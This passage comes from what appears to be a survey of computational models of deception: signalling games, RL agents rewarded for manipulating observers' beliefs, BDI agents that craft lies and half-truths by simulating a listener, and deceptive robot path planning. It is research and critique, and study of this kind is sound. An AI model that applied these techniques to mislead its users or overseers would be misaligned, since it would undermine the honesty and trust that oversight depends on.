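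When interests coincided, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. With a gap of 2 between their interests, the only equilibria are babbling ones, in which the receiver always chooses 3. In practice, senders exaggerated, but their messages still rose with the true number, and receivers trusted those messages more than was in their own interest. Less information got through as the gap widened, as the theory predicted, although it was sometimes wrong about how the players would behave.

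Crawford explains the pattern with "level-k" reasoning, in which people start from the literal meaning of a message and think only a few steps beyond it. Suppose the true number is 2 and the gap is 1. A sender who expects the receiver to believe the message sends 3. A receiver who expects this subtracts 1, and a sender who expects the subtraction sends 4. Each player reasons correctly, but from a belief about the other that may be wrong.

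An extra step can also produce a double bluff. In Crawford's example, from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lies in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. His fleeing enemy Cao Cao thinks the fires are a trick to scare him off that road, so he takes it and runs into the ambush.

### When some guards are honest

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, models deception among players, some of whom follow fixed rules. His main example is the Allied landing of 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy. Some senders in the model always tell the truth about their plans and others always lie. Some receivers always believe what they hear and others always assume the opposite. The remaining players are sophisticated and know how common each type is. When sophisticated players are rare, the sophisticated sender picks the message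 that fools the most common type of receiver. When sophisticated players are common, the outcome is the same as if nobody had spoken.

A simpler version for the depots keeps the searcher rational and adds honest guards. Let $h$ be the share of guards who always tell the truth. The rest are strategic and want the searcher to fail. The searcher knows $h$ but cannot tell whether a particular guard is honest or strategic.

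If $h$ is at least one half, strategic guards can lie every time. A statement is then true with probability $h$, so the searcher does best to follow it (at exactly one half, following it is as good as anything else). If $h$ is below one half, strategic guards who always lied would make most statements false, and the searcher would go to the other depot. They must therefore tell the truth just often enough to leave the searcher with even odds. If $t$ is the probability that a strategic guard tells the truth, this requires $h + (1-h)t = 0.5$, so

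$$t = \frac{0.5 - h}{1 - h}$$

| Share of honest guards | Strategic guards tell the truth | Searcher finds the supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 0.6 | never | 60% |
| 0.8 | never | 80% |

With 80 per cent honest guards, a strategic guard's lie succeeds every time. It is also deceptive in Sobel's sense, because saying "West" would have brought the searcher's belief closer to the truth. The searcher is still right to listen, since ignoring all guards would cut the searcher's success rate from 80 to 50 per cent. When honest guards are in the minority, the others' lies prevent the searcher from learning anything even from the honest guards' true statements.

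A credulous searcher, who assumes every guard is honest, does much worse. If only 20 per cent of guards are honest and the dishonest ones know the searcher is credulous, the dishonest guards always lie and the searcher succeeds one time in five. Unlike the rational searcher, the credulous one has beliefs that are wrong on average.

Honest guards also let strategic ones gain trust by imitating them. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies repeated dealings with a sender whose motives are uncertain. Friendly senders always tell the truth, and hostile ones do the same until the stakes are high enough, then lie and use up the trust they have built.

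Trust can grow quickly in the depot example. Suppose that 20 per cent of guards are honest and that strategic guards treat each day as a separate game. One statement that proves true raises the searcher's estimate of the probability that the guard is honest from 0.2 to 0.4, and a second raises it to 0.8. On the third day, a strategic guard can expect the searcher to believe a lie. Guards who plan ahead have more reason to be truthful early on, but this makes each true statement weaker evidence of honesty.

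### Targets who reason coarsely

A searcher can also go wrong with accurate statistics. In Ettinger and Jehiel's theory of deception (2010), which Sobel works through, targets lump different situations together. Suppose half the guards are honest. The others tell the truth on Monday, when the supplies are worth little, and lie on Tuesday, when the supplies are worth a lot. The searcher knows that dishonest guards lie half the time but has never noticed that the day matters.

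On Monday the guard's statement proves true. The searcher reasons that an honest guard would certainly have told the truth and that a dishonest one would have done so half the time. The probability that this guard is honest therefore seems to be

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The actual probability is one half, because every guard tells the truth on Monday. The searcher now expects Tuesday's statement to be true with probability $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$, but the actual probability is again one half.

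This error can be expensive. Suppose the searcher could hire a helper to open the other depot, for a third of what the supplies are worth. The helper is worth hiring if the searcher has an even chance of finding the supplies alone, but not if the chance is five in six. The dishonest guard gives up Monday's supplies to keep Tuesday's. Ettinger and Jehiel's own example uses a different two-round game, but the target makes the same calculation and arrives at the same two thirds. Sobel notes that deception in that game would be impossible between fully rational players.

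In Madarász's model, which Sobel also discusses, the receiver makes a different mistake. The receiver can pay to check the sender's report, and wrongly suspects that the sender knows how much checking costs. A receiver who can check fairly cheaply therefore thinks that no sender would dare to lie and checks too rarely, while one for whom checking is expensive expects more lies than there are.

### Playing different games

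All these searchers know that the guard may be an opponent. Hypergame theory can model a searcher who doesn't, because it gives each player a separate version of the game, and the versions may disagree. Suppose the searcher mistakes the guard for a clerk who earns a tip whenever visitors find what they came for. In the searcher's version, both players want the same thing, so the guard should tell the truth and the searcher should believe it. The guard knows about the mistake, says "East" and wins, though the searcher also chose well in the game they thought they were playing.

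The searcher in the hypergame gives hostile guards zero probability, whereas a searcher who was only unsure which guards are honest would give them some and could raise it after a bad experience. In epistemic logic terms, no arrow leads to a world in which the guard is an opponent. If the clerk is supposed to know where the supplies are, an empty depot contradicts everything the searcher believed, so the modeller needs a rule for revising beliefs as well as a game.

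Researchers use both signalling games and hypergames to model computer security. A honeypot is a machine that holds nothing of value and exists to attract intruders. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) cites a signalling game by Carroll and Grosu in which the defender can disguise honeypots as ordinary computers. The intruder in that game knows that any machine may be a trap. A hypergame can represent an intruder who has never considered the possibility and is therefore playing a different game from the defender. Aitchison and colleagues use the term more loosely. They call their own game a hypergame because its players do not know each other's roles, but a game with ordinary uncertainty could also express that.

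### Learning to manipulate an observer's beliefs

So far the modeller has worked out the guard's best strategy by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program instead finds a strategy by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Aitchison and colleagues made misleading others part of the reward. They assume that an observer knows how players in each role tend to behave, and uses Bayes' rule to work out a player's role from what the player does. When the player takes action $x$, the observer multiplies the probability of the player's true role by

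$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{true}}(x)}{\sum_z \pi_z(x)\,P(z)}$$

Here $\pi_z(x)$ is the probability that someone in role $z$ would take that action, and $P(z)$ is the probability the observer gave to role $z$ beforehand. The player receives a bonus of $-\log \rho$, which is positive when the action makes the true role look less likely.

Suppose a searcher thinks it equally likely that the guard is protecting West or East, and knows that guards walk towards the depot they protect 80 per cent of the time. If a guard of West walks east, $\rho$ is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The searcher's belief in West falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the guard earns a bonus of 0.92 (using natural logarithms). If he walks west, he gets a penalty of 0.47. If the searcher were already certain of West, $\rho$ would be 1 whichever way the guard walked, so he would earn no bonus by pretending to protect East.

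In practice the player cannot see what the observer thinks. Aitchison and colleagues trained a separate part of each program to predict what the other players were predicting about that program, which is a second-order theory of mind. They used this part only to calculate the bonus and removed it after training.

Their game, *Rescue the General*, resembles party games in which players hide which side they are on. In the version they tested, four blue players know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player must find and shoot him, and one green player collects wood. Only red can see which team the others are on. Players cannot speak, so they can reveal their team or mislead others only by moving and shooting. The researchers trained four sets of players with the deception bonus for red and four without it.

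Blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 against red players trained with the bonus, compared with 0.707 against red players trained without it. A blue player who saw nothing and knew only the team sizes would score 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red players left blue players worse informed than if they had observed nothing. Their evidence is weak, because the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.617, about 0.54 to 0.70, includes 0.659.

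The deception also raised red's average score only slightly, from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where −10 means blue rescued the general and 10 means red killed him. Red still lost the great majority of its games, and the improvement appeared only at the end of training.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Either deception was worth little in this game or a good deceptive strategy was too hard to find. The green player never received a bonus but became deceptive over time. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass for green, so green had to avoid looking green to escape being shot by blue. Ward and colleagues point to another case of deception without a special reward, a negotiating program that learned to deceive by playing against copies of itself.

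These players started with no knowledge of language or people and trained for 300 million interactions. Later experiments with hidden roles have used language models, which can argue and accuse others as well as move.

### An assumed searcher

Several of these games track the searcher's probabilities exactly, so Sarkadi's complaint that strategic models leave changing knowledge implicit does not quite fit them. But they lack an account of how the searcher arrives at those probabilities. The modeller decides in advance that the searcher applies Bayes' rule, groups Monday with Tuesday, or mistakes the guard for a clerk, and usually assumes that the deceiver knows this too. Aitchison and colleagues mention a hypergame model of deception about preferences in which the deceiver has complete knowledge of the target.

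The results depend heavily on these choices, and the game gives the guard no information about what kind of searcher has arrived. Ward and colleagues define an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs, by comparing the target's decision with the one it would make if it could see the truth. But they too assume that the target makes the best possible decision given what it observes.

The games also don't represent what a message is about. Sobel points out that swapping the messages in a cheap-talk equilibrium produces another equilibrium, as long as the receiver swaps the responses too. "A truck unloaded at East this morning" is then just a third signal beside "East" and "West". The guard chooses it because a searcher who hears about a truck will think of supplies, but the model omits that reason unless the modeller adds it.

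## Dialogue models: choosing words by simulating the listener

A guard can find the remark about the truck by working out what a searcher would conclude from each possible remark. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into a procedure for BDI agents. They combined Information Manipulation Theory 2 with two factors from Interpersonal Deception Theory, the listener's trust and the speaker's skill. They left cognitive load, and with it the question of whether lying requires extra effort, for later work.

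### Finding something to say

Suppose at first no truck has come today, and the searcher asks, "Did a truck unload at East this morning?" The model has three preconditions for deception. The searcher must lack some information and know it, which is why they ask. (Sarkadi and colleagues think this condition could be dropped, since a guard can also volunteer a remark.) The searcher must not already believe what the guard wants them to believe. And the guard must have a model of the searcher's mind. Without one, the guard might say something misleading by chance, but the researchers would not call that deception.

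In the guard's stored model, the searcher has no opinion about the truck, but believes that if a truck unloaded at East, the supplies are there. The guard wants the searcher to conclude that the supplies are at East, so he tries out his possible answers in his head. If he says "No truck unloaded" and the searcher believes him, nothing in the model implies that the supplies are at East, so he drops this answer. If he says "A truck unloaded" and the searcher believes him, this and what the searcher already believes together imply that the supplies are at East.

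The half-truth formula of Sakama and colleagues assumes that the speaker has a belief about what the listener will infer. The guard gets this belief by simulating the searcher. He can also work backwards, starting from the conclusion he wants the searcher to draw, finding one of the searcher's rules that yields it, and identifying the missing premise. In 2017 work discussed by Sarkadi and colleagues, Hunter and colleagues search for a public announcement that leads its hearers to a chosen belief without contradicting what they already believe. Their hearers therefore do not end up believing everything, as van Ditmarsch's credulous hearers could. The method can address several hearers at once, but it does not represent beliefs about beliefs.

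If a truck really did unload at East and then carried everything on to West, the same search finds the same answer, and the guard deceives with a true statement. Sarkadi and colleagues allow for this, though their standard set-up needs a small change so that the guard knows the searcher's rule about trucks fails today. Without that change, the guard shares the rule, and if he knew about this truck he would himself conclude that the supplies were in East.

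The guard can search only through the answers and rules a programmer has supplied. He thinks of trucks because someone wrote a rule about trucks into his model of the searcher. He also assumes that the searcher reasons correctly. Clark's 2010 "lying machine" instead exploited common fallacies, and Clark tested it on people. Such a machine might say that if the supplies were in East there would be tyre tracks outside, and that there are tracks outside. Many people would conclude that the supplies are in East, although this does not follow.

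### Estimating the chance of success

Before speaking, the guard estimates his chance of success, $P(\theta)$:

$$P(\theta) = P(\alpha,\beta) \times P(\gamma), \qquad P(\alpha,\beta) = P(\alpha) \times P(\beta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how far the searcher trusts what the guard says, and $\beta$ is the guard's communicative skill, which in this model means his ability to read that trust. The last factor, $\gamma$, is the guard's confidence in his model of the searcher. A "reckless" guard tries to deceive the searcher if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a "cautious" one only if it is at least 0.75.

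Suppose the searcher's trust is 0.8 and the guard judges it correctly, so $P(\alpha,\beta)$ is 0.8. The guard is 70 per cent sure that the searcher associates trucks with supplies, so his estimate is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. With this estimate, a reckless guard says that a truck unloaded at East, while a cautious one admits that none did.

Sarkadi and colleagues describe a car dealer who knows that a BMW is unsafe. A customer asks about the BMW and will buy any car they believe is safe. Trust, skill and confidence are all 0.8, which gives an estimate of 0.51. The dealer is reckless and says the car is safe. The customer is sceptical by disposition but trusts this dealer enough to decide to buy the car.

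The researchers choose all three numbers by hand and do not model where they come from. The trust value could come from a record of how often the guard has been right, like the score $\tau$ that Trpin and colleagues used, but setting the other two would still require an account of how agents get to know each other.

Multiplying the numbers also assumes that they are independent. A guard who is good at reading the searcher's trust has probably also understood what the searcher believes, so his skill and confidence should rise and fall together. This correlation can change his decision. With trust at 0.95 and skill and confidence each at 0.85, the product is 0.69, and a cautious guard stays honest. If he always had both skill and confidence or neither, the estimate would be $0.95 \times 0.85$, or 0.81, and he would lie.

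The formula also treats skill oddly. Someone who reads people badly should sometimes overestimate their trust and sometimes underestimate it, but in the formula poor skill can only lower the estimate. A guard with a skill of 0.5 treats a trust of 0.8 as if it were 0.4.

### How a distrustful searcher gets misled

The searcher believes the guard's answer if their trust in the guard reaches a threshold, and otherwise believes the opposite. The threshold is 0.25 for a "credulous" searcher and 0.75 for a "sceptical" one. There are four possible results when no truck has come and the supplies are in West.

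| Guard's answer | Searcher trusts him enough | Searcher does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lie: "A truck unloaded at East" | Concludes that the supplies are in East | Thinks no truck came, so the lie fails |
| Truth: "No truck unloaded at East" | Is not misled | Thinks a truck came and concludes that the supplies are in East |

Because of these thresholds, a searcher whose trust is 0.8, whether credulous or sceptical, always believes the guard. The lie therefore works whenever the guard's model of the searcher is right. He puts the chance of that at 70 per cent, so the estimate of 0.56 is too low.

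Sarkadi and colleagues went through every pairing of guard and searcher and found that lies fail only when a reckless guard meets a sceptical searcher. The guard never overestimates the searcher's trust, so a cautious guard lies only to searchers whose trust is at least 0.75, which is enough to convince even a sceptic. A reckless guard lies only to searchers whose trust is at least 0.25, which is enough to convince a credulous one. Real liars can overestimate how much others trust them, so they presumably get caught more often.

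Sarkadi and colleagues stress the result in the bottom right of the table. In their worked example, trust is 0.4 and skill and confidence are both 0.8. The deceiver's estimate is 0.26, he is cautious, and he tells the truth. The sceptical listener takes it for a lie and reaches the false conclusion the deceiver originally wanted. The researchers call this "unintended deception" and infer that sceptical attitudes can help deceivers.

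They define successful deception by the listener's final belief and the deceiver's desire, so the case counts as a success. But they also define deception as an intention, and a guard who has decided to be honest doesn't intend to deceive. The lesson about scepticism depends on the searcher believing the opposite of the guard's answer whenever trust is below the threshold. Few sceptics follow this rule. They usually suspend judgement, and if the searcher did the same, the guard's honest answer would do no harm. The rule is also hard to defend. If trust is the probability that the guard's answer is true, a sceptical searcher with a trust of 0.6 rejects an answer that is more likely true than false, and believes its opposite.

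A guard could exploit such a searcher with a double bluff, as Sarkadi (2018) points out. The guard in the 2019 model cannot plan one, because he simulates a searcher who always believes him, even when he has estimated that the searcher's trust is low. Sarkadi and colleagues leave this case to agents with a higher-order theory of mind, but it might be enough to let the guard simulate the rule that the searcher actually uses.

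The published algorithm and the researchers' program both assume that an honest answer is harmless, so a guard who decides against deception out of caution can still lie or mislead when the truthful answer is the misleading one. Suppose again that a truck unloaded at East before driving on to West. In the published algorithm, the guard picks at random from the answers that would not lead the searcher to East. The only such answer is "No truck unloaded", which is a lie. In the researchers' program, the guard truthfully answers "A truck unloaded", which misleads the searcher exactly as a deliberate attempt would.

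### Programs that can lie

The 2019 model runs in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. Jason labels each of an agent's beliefs with its source, and Sarkadi and colleagues added a way to record what other agents believe, do not believe and would infer. The guard can therefore distinguish between knowing that the searcher has no opinion about the truck and not knowing whether the searcher has one. He starts looking for a deceptive answer only in the first case.

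The searcher also uses the labels to infer what the guard believes. An agent in this program assumes that the source of a belief also holds it. A trusting searcher who hears from the guard that a truck unloaded therefore thinks the guard believes it. A distrustful searcher stores the opposite, still with the guard as its source, and so thinks the guard believes no truck came. This inference is correct if the guard is lying but wrong if he is honest.

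*Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018) presented an earlier version of the dealer. He could lie, bullshit or deceive, but he operated with complete certainty and did not simulate the customer to find the best answer. A program can lie or bullshit without a theory of mind, because neither requires it to predict how the listener will interpret the statement. To deceive in Sarkadi's sense, it has to connect the statement to the conclusion the listener is meant to reach.

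Other programmers had studied deceptive BDI agents much earlier. *Towards deception in agents* (2003) describes a test-bed in which agents collaborate and may pass each other deceptive information. The agents range from benevolent to selfish and vary in trustworthiness. Some have mood swings when they discover that another agent has deceived them, while others hardly react. The developers used the test-bed to study how trustworthiness affects the group's performance, which the later two-agent models leave out.

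In *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, published the same year, De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003) represented mental states with belief networks, in which each belief has a probability and links show how a change in one belief affects others. They applied their simulation tool to Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is which, while one of the players tries to make the questioner choose wrongly.

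A belief network would let the guard compare remarks by how much each would change the searcher's belief. Suppose the searcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the supplies are at East, and expects a truck there on 80 per cent of days when they are and 20 per cent of days when they are not. If the searcher believes that a truck came, their belief in East rises to 0.8. Believing that the lights were on in the East depot, which the searcher expects on 60 per cent of days with supplies and 40 per cent without, would raise it only to 0.6. The if-then rules of the 2019 model cannot represent this difference, because under them a remark either implies the conclusion or has no effect.

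A program can also learn to deceive in dialogue. Efstathiou and Lemon used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a trading game in which players have incomplete information. When they also allowed it uncooperative moves, it learned to bluff and lie, and won 10.5 per cent more games than the strong agent they compared it with.

### Defending a lie under questioning

In all these examples the searcher asks once and accepts or rejects the answer. A real searcher might ask, "How do you know?" Researchers who study argument in dialogue give agents a fixed set of moves, such as asserting, accepting and challenging a claim. A challenged agent must give its reasons. In the systems that Parsons and colleagues built, agents could not lie, because they could assert only claims for which they had an acceptable argument, meaning one that survives every objection the agent knows of.

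Sklar, Parsons and Davies, in *When is it okay to lie?*, changed the rules to allow it. They could not simply add a move called "lie", because the listener can see which move the speaker is making. Instead they gave the liar a private store of false justifications, $J$. Let $\Sigma$ be the liar's own beliefs, $C$ what the listener has said so far, and $\mathcal{A}(X)$ the acceptable arguments that an agent can build from $X$. The liar may assert a falsehood $q$, with the ordinary assertion move, if

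$$(S, \neg q) \in \mathcal{A}(\Sigma \cup C) \quad \text{and} \quad (S', q) \in \mathcal{A}(\Sigma \cup C \cup J)$$

The liar's real beliefs thus support $\neg q$ with reasons $S$, while adding the false justifications $J$ lets the liar argue for $q$ with reasons $S'$. If $J$ contains only $q$, the lie is barefaced, a claim with no reasons behind it. Sklar and colleagues also describe an indirect lie, in which the speaker supports a claim with a reason they do not believe. They define lying as saying something that contradicts what the agent believes, so their definition covers a teacher who asserts a wrong answer to make a student explain the right one.

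Suppose the guard says, "The supplies are in East." The searcher challenges him, and he says that a truck unloaded there this morning, though none did. When the searcher asks who drove it, the guard has to invent a driver. Each answer commits him to more falsehoods, and the searcher may not accept even the first one. The lies can also make it harder to tell the truth later. If he complains next week that the road to East has been closed all month, he exposes the lie about the truck.

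The guard also has to remember whom he has lied to. Sklar and colleagues suggest that a liar keep a separate store of false justifications for each listener and remove a lie from it after retracting that lie. If the guard tells one searcher "East" and another "West", the two can discover the contradiction by comparing answers. He can prevent this by telling everyone the same lie, but then he cannot tell the truth even to people he would like to help.

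Sklar and colleagues argue that constructing a false justification is generally no harder for a computer than finding an acceptable argument for a truth, and may be easier in the short term. This fits the claim in Information Manipulation Theory 2 that lying takes no extra mental effort. But the computational argument covers only inventing the lie, and the guard's difficulties come mostly from maintaining it.

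Their test for a usable lie is also incomplete, because it checks the false justification only against what the liar believes and what the listener has said aloud, while the listener will check it against everything they privately know. If the searcher has walked past East and seen that the gate was rusted shut, they will reject the story about the truck at once. To foresee this, the guard needs a model of the searcher's mind, which these rules do not include.

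### Stories, and what the speaker wants

Sarkadi, McBurney and Parsons combined argument with theory of mind in a 2019 game between a deceiver and an interrogator. Sarkadi summarises it in a chapter of Castagna, Mosca and colleagues' *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020). The deceiver wins if the interrogator accepts the story that emerges from their dialogue. Both players build arguments on a pattern like the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's, which divides an argument into a claim, the evidence for it, a rule that connects the two, and backing for the rule. Each player also has a model of which arguments, attacks and backings the other knows.

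In the depot case, the guard claims that the supplies are in East, and his evidence is the truck. The rule is that trucks unload where the army keeps its supplies, and he might back it by citing a standing order. The searcher can attack any of these, or bring up the fresh tyre tracks outside West. If the guard knows the searcher has seen the tracks, he can explain them in his story from the start, for example by saying that the driver went to the wrong depot first and had to turn round.

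The chapter compares this story game with the 2018 program and the 2019 theory-of-mind model. Only the story game covers detecting deception, but it has no running program and does not represent uncertainty. The theory-of-mind model runs as a program and represents uncertainty, but its searcher only has a tendency to believe or disbelieve, which Sarkadi distinguishes from an ability to detect deception. None of the three includes an environment that the deceiver could use to mislead, so none could represent a guard who takes the label off the West depot.

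Detecting the half-truth about the truck takes more than checking facts, because the truck really did unload at East. Sarkadi (2018) gives the example of a person who hates tea but drinks it every day in front of a friend. The friend reasonably infers that the person likes tea, but would interpret the behaviour differently if they knew the person's goal. Sarkadi concludes that studying behaviour alone is a poor way to study deception. He also cites Isaac and Bridewell (2017), who argue that a machine needs a theory of mind both to deceive and to detect deception.

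The searcher could use a theory of mind to infer the guard's goal from his words, reversing the guard's own simulation. For each goal the guard might have, the searcher would work out what he would say and compare it with what he did say. A helpful guard who knows where the supplies are will usually say so. Suppose that he would mention only a truck one time in ten, that a hostile guard would do so six times in ten, and that half of all guards are hostile. A searcher who hears only about a truck should then think the guard hostile with probability $0.6/(0.6+0.1)$, or about 86 per cent, even without having caught him in a false statement.

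The searcher in the 2019 theory-of-mind model cannot reason like this, because the searcher's model of the guard includes only that he knows the answer to the question. Sarkadi and colleagues leave it to future work to model a searcher who simulates the guard.

### How much deeper reasoning helps

Once the searcher simulates the guard, the guard has a reason to simulate the searcher's simulation. The depot example shows why adding further layers can stop helping quite soon. Suppose the searcher asks directly where the supplies are, and the guard can say only "East" or "West". As in level-k reasoning, a searcher at depth 0 believes the guard, and a searcher at each greater depth expects the guard's best reply to a searcher one depth lower.

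| Searcher's depth | What the searcher does | Guard's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Believes the guard | Lie |
| 1 | Expects a lie and goes to the other depot | Tell the truth |
| 2 | Expects the truth and believes the guard | Lie |
| 3 | Expects a lie and goes to the other depot | Tell the truth |

The searcher's behaviour repeats every two steps of depth, so a guard who plans for a searcher at depth 2 says the same thing as one who plans for depth 0. Thinking further than the searcher does not in itself help the guard, because he wins only if he judges the searcher's depth correctly or is wrong by an even number of steps. For example, a guard who prepares for a searcher at depth 1 but meets one at depth 0 loses, because he tells the truth to someone who believes him. Additional depth could offer new options in games with more messages or more players.

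In *Lie to Me*, Dias, Reis and Paiva (2013) compared two depths of nested models in a version of the party game Werewolf played by five programs. One player was secretly a werewolf, and the other four were victims who tried to identify it. The werewolf had to stay hidden until the victims no longer outnumbered it. It modelled each victim with a simplified copy of its own program, which it updated with whatever that victim could perceive. Each copy could contain further copies, to any depth.

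The first-order werewolf could work out whom each victim suspected. It eliminated victims who suspected it and tried to direct suspicion at players whom nobody had accused yet. The second-order werewolf could also work out what victims believed about other players' suspicions, including the werewolf's own. It avoided attention and tried to make the victims believe that it thought as they did.

Dias and colleagues ran each version ten times. The first-order werewolf lost every game, always before the last round. The second-order one won two games and survived 0.6 turns longer on average. The researchers present this as an initial sign that a second level helps, but the evidence is weak. If the two versions were equally good and two of the twenty games ended in a win, both wins would go to the second-order version about 24 per cent of the time. The researchers also wrote a different strategy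 for each version, so lying low might account for some of the difference. Both werewolves knew the exact rules the victims used to choose suspects, which a player facing strangers would first have to find out.

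## Robots and movement: deceiving without words

The guard in the dialogue models has no body and can mislead only with words. Suppose instead that the guard is a robot that cannot speak. It has to drive to the West depot to check the supplies, and a searcher is watching from a distance to see which depot it visits. The robot can still mislead the searcher by its choice of route.

In goal recognition, an observer infers from an agent's actions where it is heading or what it wants. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) explains that researchers commonly treat deceptive planning as this inference in reverse. The planner predicts what an observer would conclude from each possible route, then picks one that leads the observer to a wrong conclusion or to none.

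### Inferring a goal from a route

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, give the example of a convoy that is taking an important passenger to one of five places, while an enemy waits to find out which one before sending an assassin. Their model observer assumes that travellers do not waste effort. For a start $s$, a possible goal $g$ and a current position $n$, the observer calculates

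$$\text{costdif}(s,g,n) = \text{optc}(n,g) - \text{optc}(s,g)$$

where optc is the cost of the cheapest route between two points. The lower the cost difference, the likelier the goal. All goals count as equally likely at the start.

On a grid, the robot moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, and each step costs 1. The robot starts at (5,0), West is at (0,10) and East is at (10,10), so both depots are 15 steps away. If the searcher sees the robot at (7,10), West is 7 steps away and East is 3. The cost differences are $7-15=-8$ for West and $3-15=-12$ for East, so East looks more likely.

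The formula uses only the robot's start and current position, so a planner can work out in advance which depot will look more likely at each square. But this means the model observer ignores the robot's route, even if the robot has just turned round.

### Hiding the goal or feigning another

Masters and Sardina borrow two terms from earlier theorists of deception. Dissimulation hides the true goal, while simulation makes a false one look more likely. On the depot grid, the robot can do either, or it can drive left and then up, which reveals from the first step that its goal is West.

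| Route to West | Total steps | Steps after which East looks likelier | Steps after which the depots tie | Steps after which West looks likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 5, up 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Up 10, left 5 (hides West) | 15 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Right 2, up 10, left 7 (feigns East) | 19 | 13 | 1 | 5 |

Hiding the goal adds no steps here, because driving up the middle is also a shortest route. Pretending to head for East adds four. For Masters and Sardina, a step is truthful only if the real goal looks likelier than every other, so a tie still counts as deceptive. The last deceptive point on both misleading routes is (5,10), and only the last five steps reveal the goal.

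No route can do better. The tipping point between the depots lies on the shortest route from one to the other, where their cost differences are equal. Let $a$ be the distance from the start to West, $b$ the distance from the start to East, $c$ the distance between the depots, and $\beta$ the distance from West to the tipping point. Then $\beta - a = (c - \beta) - b$, which gives

$$\beta = \frac{c+a-b}{2} = \frac{10+15-15}{2} = 5$$

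Every square within five steps of West reveals the goal. A robot that started at (0,0), directly below West, would have $\beta = 0$. It could drive straight up, and the searcher could not tell which goal it was heading for until it stopped, because a shortest route to East also passes through West.

The two misleading routes reveal the goal equally late, but they affect a searcher who has to choose a depot early in different ways. If the robot drives up the middle, the searcher can only guess and is right half the time, whereas if it drives up the right-hand side, the searcher goes to East. By Sarkadi's definition, only the second route is clearly deception, since the first need not give the searcher a false belief.

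Masters and Sardina tested their planners on 50 problems built from video-game maps, each with several possible goals. The shortest routes had an average length of 216, compared with 375 for routes that went to a false goal first. Another planner avoided every square where the real goal looked likeliest until it reached the tipping point, where avoiding them was no longer possible. Its routes averaged only 249. Both this planner and the false-goal strategy kept the observer deceived until the tipping point. Quicker methods, which aimed for that point without checking the squares on the way, often revealed the real goal early.

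The observer in these tests was a program that made the same kind of inference as the planner, so the tests don't show how well the routes would fool people. Masters and Sardina expect a person to realise that a place is not the goal once the traveller has reached it and moved on. A searcher who sees the robot turn round at (7,10) might also become suspicious, although the formula still favours East at (6,10).

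*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to plans that need not involve travel. For example, a robot preparing one of two orders could begin with the items that both require. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes robots that plan a short stretch, move and plan again. In each round, the planner weighs progress towards the goal against deception, and can add penalties for lateness or jerky movement. The user can change the goals and weights between rounds.

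### Deceptive arm motion

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, studied the same problem at the scale of a robot reaching for one of two bottles. They first asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. In about two thirds of the drawings, the disc made an exaggerated move towards the wrong goal before turning to the real one. In 14 per cent it switched back and forth between the goals, and in 5 per cent its path stayed ambiguous.

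Their mathematical model gives the observer a probability for each goal $G$, given the robot's motion $\xi$ from its start $S$ to its current position $Q$:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G)$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the motion so far and $V_G$ is the lowest possible cost of reaching $G$ from a given position. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, leaving $-(V_G(Q)-V_G(S))$ in the exponent. This is the negative of Masters and Sardina's cost difference. With a cost of 1 per step on the depot grid, one step to the right would make the searcher 88 per cent sure of East, and two steps 98 per cent sure. Dragan and colleagues instead used a cost based on squared speed for their robots.

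The robot then chooses the motion that minimises the probability of its actual goal, summed over the whole movement. With two goals, this produces the exaggerated swing that most people had drawn. If the robot instead keeps the two probabilities as close as possible, it moves ambiguously.

Dragan and colleagues showed 234 online participants videos of a moving disc, stopped each video partway through the movement, and asked which goal the disc was heading for. The model's path deceived far more people than a straight line did, and about as many as a professional animator's path. It was less deceptive near the end, when 65 per cent of viewers recognised the real goal. One amateur's path, in which the disc seemed to hover around the wrong goal, worked better at that stage.

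In a further test with 313 participants, exaggeration deceived the most people and switching the fewest. Ambiguous motion left many viewers unsure, as intended, but a surprising number were very confident that the disc was heading for one goal when it was moving straight up the middle. The model does not predict this effect. A robot that only hides its goal may therefore still leave some observers with a false belief.

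The method also worked on a robot arm with seven joints, in a study with 120 participants. Some of those it fooled reasoned much as the model assumes, thinking that the first movement to the left would be inefficient if the robot wanted the other bottle. When the arm changed direction, some dismissed this as an adjustment of its angle.

### Deceiving the same person again

A searcher who repeatedly sees the robot move toward the wrong depot can learn to choose the other one. Dragan and colleagues tested this over six rounds with 51 participants. The exaggerated motion fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous motion fooled about 40 per cent. By the sixth round, the ambiguous motion was more effective.

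The researchers also tried a mixed strategy, based on a zero-sum game like the depot signalling game. Their robot always deceived in the first round, when nobody expected it, and afterwards signalled the true goal or the false one with equal probability. Over all six rounds, this strategy fooled more people than either of the others.

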